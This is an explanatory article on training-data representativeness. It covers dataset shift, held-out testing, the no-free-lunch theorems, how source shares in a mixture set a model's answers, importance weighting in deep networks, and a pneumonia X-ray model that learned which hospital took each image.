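# Training-data representativeness and how the composition of a dataset shapes a model's behaviour

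## The assumption that training examples resemble future inputs

Training-data representativeness is the degree to which the examples a machine-learning model learns from match, in kind and in proportion, the inputs it receives in use. A model here is a rule with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect examples, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the parameters until the rule's outputs fit those examples. The make-up of the examples therefore shapes what the model does, and whoever chooses, writes or publishes them has some influence over its behaviour, intended or not.

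Survey statisticians have long known this problem. A pollster who reaches only people at home in the daytime gets a skewed picture of the electorate. In machine learning, a model trained on a skewed sample is then used to sort mail, grade loan applications or answer questions, often for people whom the sample missed.

The *training distribution* is the mix of inputs and answers, in their proportions, from which the training examples come. The *deployment distribution* is the mix that occurs when the finished model is in use. Training data are *representative* when their proportions match those of the deployment distribution. *Dataset shift* is any difference between the two distributions.

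### Fitting a model to examples

Take a spam filter. Each training example is a pair: an input x (an email) and the right answer y (spam or not spam). A loss function puts a number on how bad an answer is, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, define the *empirical risk* of a rule f as its average loss over the n examples in hand:

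R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Empirical risk minimisation* means choosing, from some family of rules, the one with the lowest average. In practice a computer creeps towards it. It picks an example or a small batch, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss there, makes the change, and starts again. (Small changes need a loss that varies smoothly, so developers usually train on a graded stand-in for right-or-wrong.)

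What the owner of the filter wants is something else: a low *risk*, R(f), which is the expected loss on a fresh email. Hardt and Recht connect the two with an identity that they cheerfully call a tautology:

R(f) = R_S(f) + [R(f) − R_S(f)]

Training reduces the first term. The term in brackets is the *generalisation gap*, and the equation doesn't guarantee that it is small. A filter that only stored every training email with its label would have an empirical risk of zero but no basis for classifying new emails.

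The usual reason for expecting a small gap is the *i.i.d. assumption* ("independent and identically distributed"), which is that every example, past and future, is a separate random draw from the same distribution. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with a poll that repeatedly picks a voter uniformly at random from the whole electorate. Because the draws are independent, flukes in single examples tend to cancel as the number of examples grows, and the average settles. That average is also right for future inputs because they come from the same distribution.

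Real data fairly often violate both parts of this assumption. Google's *peril of overfitting*, a page from its machine-learning course, describes a model that chooses advertisements partly based on which ones the user has already seen, so one example influences the next.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Even when the assumption holds, a low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new inputs, because the training procedure picked the rule for doing well on the training examples. Theorists can bound the gap between training error and error on new inputs in advance, using the number of examples and the flexibility of the family of rules. For deep neural networks, those bounds are close to useless. *Generalization in Classification*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says they would require perhaps trillions of examples, where thousands are often enough.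 Developers therefore set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and count the model's errors on the part they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes machine learning as depending on this "one simple trick".

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for n independent test examples, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n) (two-sided form; Chan, 2020, lecture slides). With 10,000 examples and a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the exponent is −2 × 0.0004 × 10,000 = −8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007. The measured error therefore lies within 2 points of the true error with probability above 99.9%. This bound does not depend on the model's size or internal workings.

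To halve the typical error of the estimate, a developer needs four times as many test examples, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. The guarantee also applies only if nobody used the test set to choose the model. If a developer tries twenty models on the same set, each at 95% confidence, about one misleading score is expected. And if a developer designs a model in response to the last model's score, the test examples are no longer fresh data for the new model.

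A bigger limitation is that the "true error" in Hoeffding's inequality is the error on the distribution that supplied the test examples, which may differ from the distribution of future inputs. Randomly splitting a dataset produces training and test sets that resemble each other even when the whole dataset is unrepresentative, so the test score cannot reveal a fault that both sets share.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recounts a case from its writers' own experience, in which a start-up wasted a significant sum of money developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The start-up had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. The writers told the company that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age,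 hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and much else besides the disease. A random split would have put students and patients in both the training and test sets, so the test score would have been very high.

### When the proportions change

The blood samples were unsuitable from the start. A model can also perform poorly in use when its training data contain every kind of input it will encounter, but in different proportions.

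Suppose a model has a 1% error rate on its training distribution. Half of those errors come from one rare kind of input, which makes up 0.5% of the data and which the model always gets wrong. The other half are spread across the other inputs. Now suppose the rare kind makes up 20% of the inputs in deployment.

| Kind of input | Error rate on it | Share in training | Adds to training error | Share in deployment | Adds to deployment error |
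|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare kind | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 20% | 20 points |
| Everything else | about 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 80% | about 0.4 points |
| All inputs | | 100% | 1% | 100% | about 20.4% |

The model and its behaviour on every input are the same in both cases. A random test set of 10,000 would contain about 50 inputs of the rare kind, and the model would fail all 50, but its overall accuracy would still be 99%. Someone could find the problem by breaking the errors down by kind, but they would need to know which kinds to look for.

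The *density ratio* measures how far the proportions have moved. For each kind of input it is the share in deployment divided by the share in training, here 0.20/0.005 = 40 for the rare kind and about 0.8 for the rest. Write w for the largest ratio over all inputs. Deployment error is a sum, over kinds of input, of share times error rate. Each deployment share is at most w times the matching training share, so the whole sum is at most w times the training error:

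deployment error ≤ w × training error

In the example, this gives a ceiling of 40 × 1% = 40%. The actual deployment error is about half of that because half of the training errors fell on ordinary inputs, which became slightly less common. If the model had made errors only on the rare kind of input, its training error would have been 0.5% and its deployment error 20%, which equals the bound of 40 × 0.5%.

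Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, prove this inequality and conclude that a developer who can learn a task to any desired accuracy without a shift can also do so with one. The developer only has to aim for a training error w times smaller, and the extra data needed grows as a polynomial in w, which theorists consider manageable. If w is 40, guaranteeing 1% error in deployment requires a training error of 0.025%.

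How much this bound helps depends on the task. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects impossibility results in which a learner with a large labelled sample still fails on the new distribution, even though the density ratio is favourable. These results are consistent with the bound, because it multiplies the training error and so helps only when that error can be made tiny, which isn't possible on many real tasks.

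The bound also requires that the right answer for any given input be the same in training and deployment, and that every kind of input in deployment had some chance of appearing in training. If a kind has a training share of zero, its ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no upper limit. If the ratios are finite and known, developers can correct for them during training by importance weighting, which counts some examples more heavily than others.

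### Kinds of dataset shift

The worked example is a case of *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates it with a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them.

In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. For example, a disease may become more common but still produce the same symptoms. Developers can also cause label shift by balancing a training set. If the set has 1,000 categories and exactly 1,000 images of each, the model learns to treat all categories as equally common, which they never are in the photographs people take.

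*Concept shift* is a change in the correct answer for the same input. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness get revised, job titles change meaning, and Americans in different regions use different words for the same soft drink. The density ratio over inputs doesn't help here, because it can equal 1 everywhere even when the answers differ.

These kinds of shift can occur together, and sometimes using the model causes the shift. In the textbook's example, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender bases decisions on this pattern, applicants notice and all start wearing Oxfords, so footwear no longer predicts repayment.

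### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Every learning method makes some assumption about how the future relates to the past. The simplest demonstration is an extreme concept shift. Suppose emails look exactly as before but all the labels flip, so that spam now counts as wanted mail and vice versa. A filter that had a 1% error rate would now have a 99% error rate. No method could detect this change from the old data and the new emails without their labels.

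David Hume made the general point in 1739. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, inferring from past loaves of bread that the next one will be nourishing assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish that principle, since the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument that the principle will keep holding because it has held so far already relies on it.

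The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, are a mathematical analogue of Hume's first step. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check by hand. Every morning for three days, someone predicts from the previous days alone whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Any method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Every method therefore has an average error of one half across the 8 histories, so a method that expects more of the same does no better on average than one that always expects a change.

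Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some readers, that all learning algorithms are equally good or equally unjustified, and their objection looks right. The average counts every history as equally likely, which assumes that past breakfasts carry no information about future ones. Learning is impossible in such a world, so it is unsurprising that all methods tie. The weaker result that holds without this assumption is that any method that works from data alone will fail in some situation where another method succeeds. Every such method has an *inductive bias*, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, and it does well only where that leaning fits the situation.

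One response to Hume's problem of induction is to keep the assumptions local. The philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha deny that all inference rests on a single principle that nature is uniform. On this view, each inference needs its own assumption, which people can examine on its merits. That assumption will need support in turn, so Hume's problem remains. The i.i.d. assumption is local in this sense. The owner of a spam filter need not believe that nature is uniform, only that next month's mail will be much like last month's. There is good reason to doubt even this, because spammers change their messages to get past filters.

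### Learning without a fixed distribution

One branch of the theory, *online learning*, does not assume that examples are drawn from a distribution. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one the learner makes a prediction, sees the right answer, is penalised for any mistake and adjusts. The sequence can come from anywhere, including from an opponent who is trying to cause mistakes.

The oldest guarantee of this type concerns the perceptron, an image classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, classifies them by the sign of that sum, and corrects the weights after each mistake. Hardt and Recht recount a later theorem showing that the perceptron makes a limited number of mistakes on any sequence that some weighted sum could classify perfectly. In the classical form the limit is (r/γ)², where r is the length of the longest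 input vector and γ is the margin by which the perfect rule separates the two classes. If r/γ is 10, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

Usually no perfect rule exists, so theorists instead bound the *regret*, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule, in hindsight, from a comparison set. A standard method gives each rule in the set a weight, shrinks the weights of rules that do badly in each round, and follows a rule chosen at random in proportion to the weights. With N rules and T rounds, its expected regret is at most √(T·ln N / 2) for every possible sequence. For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5 percentage points of error.

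This result does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because it only compares the learner with the best rule in the set. If every rule in the set is wrong half the time, the learner can be wrong half the time too and still have no regret. Unlike results in the i.i.d. setting, it does not guarantee a particular error rate on future inputs. The learner also has to find out the right answer after each round and keep adjusting. Regret over past rounds therefore puts no limit on the errors of a model that its developer has stopped updating and released. Many deployed models are no longer updated, and nobody ever supplies the right answer to many of the questions people ask them.

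### Representative of what?

One can say which population the training data should match for the spam filter or the blood test, but even this is difficult for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Developers train language models in stages, each with its own training distribution. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in general text. The text itself supplies the right answers, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the amount of text at trillions of tokens, drawn from web pages, books, academic papers, social media and other sources, often including program code. *Midtraining* is a shorter stage on selected text. *Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant, first by training it on example answers and then by rewarding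 good outputs. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen dataset.

Within pretraining, something like the i.i.d. assumption can be made to hold. Neighbouring words depend on each other, but *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) suggests treating each stretch of text as long as the model can read at once as a single example. When shuffled, these stretches are close to independent draws from the collection. Testing on a held-out slice then measures how well the model predicts more text from the same collection. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) calls such a collection a convenience sample, meaning text that was available, with complex biases in what was included.

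People use the model to get legal advice, bug fixes and birthday poems, not to predict more of the collection. Hardt and Recht warned in 2021 that even a random sample of spoken English sentences is hard to define. A random sample of requests to a chatbot is harder to define, because the requests depend partly on the chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what a user types next depends on the model's last response, the design of the interface and the work the user is doing. Writing down a probability distribution over all possible inputs gives no reason to think that users will follow it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, goes further and calls the i.i.d. framework "broken beyond repair" for evaluating such models. One of its reasons is that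 evaluators want test questions unlike anything in the training data, since otherwise they may be measuring memorisation.

Some laws now require data to be "representative", but when Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) looked for a generally accepted definition in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, they found several competing ones. One is a *miniature*, which copies the proportions of the population, so a group that makes up 0.5% of people makes up 0.5% of the sample. Another is *coverage*, which requires enough examples of every relevant group, whatever its size, and so may need many more examples of rare groups than a miniature would contain. In the worked example above, a developer who aimed for coverage would have collected far more examples of the rare kind, and the model might have learned to handle it before it became common.

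*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written with safety certification in mind, states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Coverage is an easier goal in that case, but someone still has to decide which groups and topics are relevant and how much coverage is enough. Developers of language models often use test scores to decide. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), they commonly run the training several times with different balances of text, code and mathematics to improve results on particular benchmarks. The benchmarks then serve as a substitute for the unknown population, so the people who wrote them influence the mix of training data.

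## How the share of a kind of input sets its weight in what is learned

When a developer adds medical text to a training set to make a model better at medicine, how much the model's answers change depends on what else is in the set. For an idealised model, a short formula gives the exact size of the change. One consequence is that a source with a tenth of the text can influence the answer to a particular question more than the other nine tenths do.

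### The mixture formula

Take a model that answers a single yes-or-no question by giving a probability q to "yes" and 1 − q to "no". The standard loss for this kind of output is the *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer in the training example. If the answer is "yes" in 83% of the examples, the average loss is

−0.83 × ln(q) − 0.17 × ln(1 − q)

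The slope of this expression is −0.83/q + 0.17/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.83. The average loss there is about 0.46. It rises to 0.79 at q = 0.99, because each "no" then incurs a very large loss, and to 0.69 at q = 0.5. Minimising log loss therefore makes a model reproduce the frequencies in its training data.

Now let the examples come from several sources. Write w_k for the share of source k, p_k(x) for how often the input x occurs within that source (its density there), and p_k(y|x) for how often the answer y goes with x there. A random training example comes from source k and consists of x and y with probability w_k × p_k(x) × p_k(y|x). Adding this up over the sources, and dividing by the total probability of meeting x, gives the predictor with the lowest log loss:

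p(y|x) = sum over k of [w_k × p_k(x) × p_k(y|x)] / sum over k of [w_k × p_k(x)]

*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) uses this result, which also holds for squared error, as the basis of a method for choosing data mixtures. A source's influence at a given input is its share of the mixture times its density at that input, divided by the sum of those products over all sources.

Suppose source A makes up 90% of the text and source B 10%. On some question, 90% of the answers in A are "yes", compared with 20% in B. If the question comes up at the same rate per word in both, each source's weight equals its share of the text, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

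But if B is a specialist source, the question might come up in 1% of its text and only 0.1% of A's. A's text on the question then makes up 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09% of the whole collection, and B's makes up 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.10%. B has slightly more than half of the influence, and the probability of "yes" falls to 0.53. If the developer doubles the amount of B and keeps A the same, the probability falls to 0.42.

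| Training data | Influence of A | Influence of B | Probability of "yes" | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question equally common in A and B | 90% | 10% | 0.83 | yes |
| Question ten times as common in B | 47% | 53% | 0.53 | yes |
| The same, with 20% more of B | 43% | 57% | 0.50 | tie |
| The same, with twice as much of B | 31% | 69% | 0.42 | no |

How much users notice depends on how the model turns probabilities into words. If it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, doubling B changes about one answer in nine. But developers often set models to favour the most likely words, a practice that *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) calls greedy decoding. A model that always gives its most likely answer would switch from "yes" every time to "no" every time if the amount of B rose by more than 20%.

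Someone who wanted to change only this answer could do it with even less text by adding only documents about the question. Expanding B by 20% adds 2% to the whole collection, but 99% of that addition is about other things. The relevant part is 0.02% of the collection, or two documents for every 10,000 if all are the same length.

For a language model, the input x is all the text so far, including its style. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, a 2023 paper, gives the matching formula for sequences, which multiplies each source's starting weight by the probability that the source gives to the text so far. Suppose a user phrases the question in the jargon of B, and this wording is 100 times as probable in B as in A. With shares of 90% and 10%, the influence of B rises to 100/(100 + 9), or 92%, and the probability of "yes" drops to 0.26. Two people who ask the same thing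 in different words can therefore get different answers, each typical of texts worded like that person's question.

The same mathematics limits how much a small share can worsen predictions. On a text from a source with share w, the total log loss of the ideal mixture exceeds that of a model of that source alone by at most log(1/w). For a share of 1%, this is 6.6 bits over the whole text, however long it is, or about the loss from guessing seven coin flips. An ideal predictor needs only a few distinctive words to identify a rare source, and then predicts it nearly as well as a model of that source alone.

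### Overlapping and separate inputs

The shares drop out of the formula when the sources have no inputs in common. Suppose A is all English and B is all Finnish. The density of A is zero on a Finnish input, so A disappears from both sums. The share of B is then a factor in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels. The ideal answer to a Finnish question therefore depends only on the Finnish texts, whether they make up half of the data or a thousandth.

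Share still matters in practice, because a real model has to estimate those answers from a limited number of examples. If 20% of the answers in B are "yes", an estimate from 100 examples is typically off by about 4 percentage points, and one from 10,000 examples by about 0.4. Raising the share of B makes the model more accurate on Finnish without pulling its English answers towards the Finnish ones. Language models show a similar pattern with facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which recall of a fact improves with the number of times it appears in training and with the size of the model.

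When a model lacks the capacity to learn two kinds of input, fitting one better can mean fitting the other worse. Suppose a model predicts y = c × x, where c is its only adjustable number, but the truth is y = x². The inputs are 1 and 3, so the right answers are 1 and 9, and no value of c fits both. If 90% of the examples have the input 1, the lowest squared error is at c = 2, and the model is off by 1 on the common input and by 3 on the rare one. With equal shares, c becomes 2.8, and the errors are 1.8 and 0.6. Giving more weight to one input makes the model worse on the other, even though both right answers follow the same rule.

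Adding one more parameter removes the trade-off between the two inputs. The model c × x + d × x² fits both exactly with c = 0 and d = 1, at any shares above zero. So the effect of a change in the data depends partly on the model. Added data that displaces other knowledge in a small network may do no harm in a large one. In language models, a shortage of capacity can even create a threshold share below which the model learns almost nothing from a source.

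Real collections contain all of these cases at once. English and Finnish news cover overlapping subjects even though they share few words. A model that represents both using the same concepts may carry an answer from one to the other, in which case the terms in the formula no longer cancel cleanly.

### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* is a classical statistical correction for data in the wrong proportions. It multiplies the loss on each training example by a weight, normally the density ratio, which is the input's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the weighted loss on the training set is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment.

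In the one-parameter example, suppose the training shares are 90% and 10% but the two inputs are equally common in deployment. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the common input and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the rare one. Applying them changes c from 2 to 2.8 without any new data. The weights don't change the two-parameter model because it already fits both inputs.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, for models with a fixed number of parameters, the need to weight training examples depends on whether some setting of the parameters matches the true relationship between inputs and outputs. If one does, ordinary training finds it given enough data, and weighting is unnecessary. If none does, training without weights finds the best compromise for the training distribution, which can be a poor one for deployment. Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the result to kernel ridge regression,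 a family of methods that includes very flexible models. Flexibility reduces the need for weights by bringing the model closer to the true relationship, but doesn't always remove that need. For example, a model that produces only smooth curves can only approximate a relationship with a sudden jump.

Weights also add noise. Recall the earlier example, in which a rare kind of input made up 0.5% of the training data and 20% of deployment. In a training set of 10,000, the 50 rare examples each get a weight of 40, and the other 9,950 get about 0.8. A standard measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*, which *FOSSIL* (2025) defines as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

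10,000² / (50 × 40² + 9,950 × 0.8²) ≈ 1,160

The weighted set of 10,000 is about as informative as 1,160 equally weighted examples. One wrong label among the 50 rare examples now does as much damage as 50 wrong labels elsewhere.

Weighting training examples to fully match the deployment proportions is not always best. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) shows this for linear regression on two groups whose proportions change. Matching the deployment proportions minimises systematic error, but keeping the training proportions minimises random error, so with limited data the best weights usually lie in between. A cruder fix is to cap the largest weights, and Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen cap can make learning faster. Developers rarely know the true ratios of deployment to training proportions, so they have to estimate them.

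### Why weights fade in some networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example, in which case, on Shimodaira's account, weighting the examples would have little effect. Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). In some runs they reduced the weight of one class by factors of up to 256. They then counted how often each network output "dog" for test images of cats and dogs, images of eight other things such as trucks, and random noise.

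Early in training, networks that gave more weight to dogs answered "dog" more often, as expected. The differences shrank as training continued, and for most weightings the final networks were indistinguishable from one trained without weighting. A majority vote over nine networks with different random starting points decided each weighting's label for a test image. On a typical image, 82% of the weightings gave the same label. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time, so by this rough comparison the weighting affected the labels no more than the starting point did.

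The weights may have had no effect because the labels gave them no real conflict to settle. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. Weights still made no meaningful difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones. The formula implies that weights should matter when very similar images have conflicting labels, but it describes an ideal predictor of the whole distribution. A network that has memorised its finite sample no longer has to average those labels.

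When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network still favoured the other class at the end of training, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A network trained this long learns more from ten different cat photographs than from one with a weight of 10, because the extra photographs contain new information about what cats look like, while the weight only repeats what the network has already fitted.

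This happens because of the shape of the log loss. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, its loss shrinks roughly as e^(−m), where the margin m is how far the model's output is past the boundary. A network that classifies every example correctly can still reduce its loss by scaling up its outputs, which multiplies all the margins. Suppose two examples have margins of s and 2s, where s grows during training, and the second has a weight of 256. Their losses are e^(−s) and 256 × e^(−2s). The weighted example has the larger loss at first, but the two are equal at about s = 5.5, and by s = 10 the unweighted one has about 86 times as much loss. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary matter, whatever their weights.

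Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weighting examples doesn't change the boundary that a linear classifier approaches in training. Training moves the boundary towards the one with the widest gap between the classes. Giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it that many times, and repeating a point doesn't change the width of any gap.

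Wang and colleagues argue that the loss function causes this problem and that weighting can work well in large networks. They replace the exponential tail of the log loss with one that falls off as a power, for instance as 1/m. In the two-example case, the losses become 1/s and 256/(2s). Their ratio is 128 at every value of s, so the weight keeps its effect. They prove that the final boundary of a linear classifier trained with such a loss depends on the weights.

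They also tested the idea on networks that fitted all their training data. One dataset had ten cats for every dog, and another consisted of celebrity portraits in which the smallest of four groups had only 33 images. With weights, the new loss beat the log loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. Raising the weights to a power above 1 helped further. This agrees with their theory, in which the best weight for a minority outnumbered 10 to 1 is on the order of 1,000. The advantage over other remedies was smaller. Discarding examples from the larger class was a strong competitor, and one rival method did 2% better on the cats and dogs after a thorough search for its settings.

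The reply seems right about the cause, but it changes less in practice than its title suggests because the log loss remains standard. Developers who keep the log loss can stop training early or use *L2 regularisation*, which penalises large parameters and so prevents the endless scaling-up. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored part of the effect of the weights, but not *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large parameters.

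Later work mostly supports this account. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment on a smaller scale, and the effect of the importance weights disappeared by about epoch 230. Vo also trained two models on points in two interlocking crescents. A small neural network separated the crescents and reached the same result whatever the importance weights. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight line, had to misclassify some points, and the importance weights still determined which ones.

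*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains the early phase of training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without re-weighting, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare ones by step 150, and told the two rare ones apart only at step 183. With re-weighting, it was improving on all of them by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to learn a distinction between two classes falls with the square root of the number of examples per class, so a tenfold imbalance makes the rare classes take about three times as long to learn. The end point is the same with or without re-weighting. Share affects the order in which such a network learns distinctions, so stopping early can leave the later ones unlearned.

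### How far this applies to language models

The effect of weights fades only once the network stops making mistakes on its training data, which does not normally happen when a language model is pretrained. The same opening words lead to different continuations in different documents, and a collection of trillions of tokens is too large for the model to memorise in full. In this respect a language model resembles Vo's straight line more than the network that separated the crescents. Upsampling a source should therefore have a lasting effect. Even in fine-tuning, where developers go over a small dataset several times, they usually stop before the effect of weights fades. Byrd and Lipton weighted the examples while fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect took more than 100 epochs to settle, while the usual practice at the time was to train for three or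 four.

Some indirect evidence on whether a language model's probabilities follow the mixture formula comes from *calibration*. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Models that had only been through pretraining were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The proposed reason is that training tends to find simple ways to reduce the log loss, such as lowering a model's confidence on questions where it is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time.

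Calibration is a weaker condition than the formula, however. If 83% of the answers were "yes", a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.83 on every question would be perfectly calibrated, even if it had learned nothing about which questions had that answer.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tests this more directly. He trained the type of network used in language models on mathematics problems in which half of the solutions were correct and half were wrong. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would assign half of the probability to the correct solution and divide the other half among the wrong ones.

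When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 49% to 51%, very close to what the formula predicts. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 54% to 57%. Krestnikov also varied the number of random errors in models of 86 million parameters. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still got 36%, well above its 20% share of the data. Random errors thus had less weight than their frequency would predict. Consistent errors kept their full weight, except under a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. That rule lost some probability to the correct solution, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify.

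Krestnikov also varied the proportion of false solutions for the consistent rule. When 60% of the solutions were false, the model rated the false one as more likely in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, it did so in 90% of pairs. These are small models trained on artificial arithmetic, and he makes no claims about commercial systems. Still, the results suggest that a group of writers who all make the same false statement would influence a model roughly in proportion to their share, and that the same number of people making unrelated errors would have less influence.

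The formula is probably least exact on contested questions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* reports that a distribution over next words is harder to learn the more evenly it is spread, based on theory and experiments on synthetic and real text. A model may learn that one answer is nearly universal more accurately than it learns a split of 53 to 47. When the split is nearly even, a small error is enough to change which answer is most likely.

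Information in the prompt can also override what a model learned in training, for example when a user pastes in a document that contradicts it. How often the subject appeared in training affects this too. *Memory vs. Context?* compared 31 models and found that they tended more towards the memorised answer when they were larger or when the question was about a more frequently mentioned subject, although model families differed a good deal.

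Post-training by reward weakens the link further, because it replaces the log loss with a different objective. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same in the models they tested, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. It attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Under that scoring, a model that puts the chance of "yes" at 0.53 scores higher by always answering "yes" than by answering "I don't know".

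## A pneumonia detector that relied on which hospital took the X-ray

Hospitals use different scanners, and some treat much sicker patients than others. When developers pool X-rays from several hospitals, the look of an image can therefore reveal how likely the patient is to be ill, even if the lungs are hard to read. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave the clearest early demonstration that a neural network will use this information.

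They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana images were of outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

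Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested them on images not used in training. They measured accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
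|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the joint network scored 0.931 on the pooled test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the same images split by hospital, about the same as the single-hospital networks.

The pooled score is high because it includes comparisons between hospitals. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule could therefore score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, which happens in 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of pairs. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from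 the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861. The joint network's scores within each hospital were modest, so to reach 0.931 it must have ranked nearly all of the cross-hospital pairs correctly.

A random test split could not reveal this problem, as with the start-up's blood test, but the images from Indiana did. The joint network's AUC on them was 0.815, well below its 0.931 in the pooled test. At a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the network also flagged 77% of the images without pneumonia. In the pooled test, it flagged 29% of such images at about the same sensitivity.

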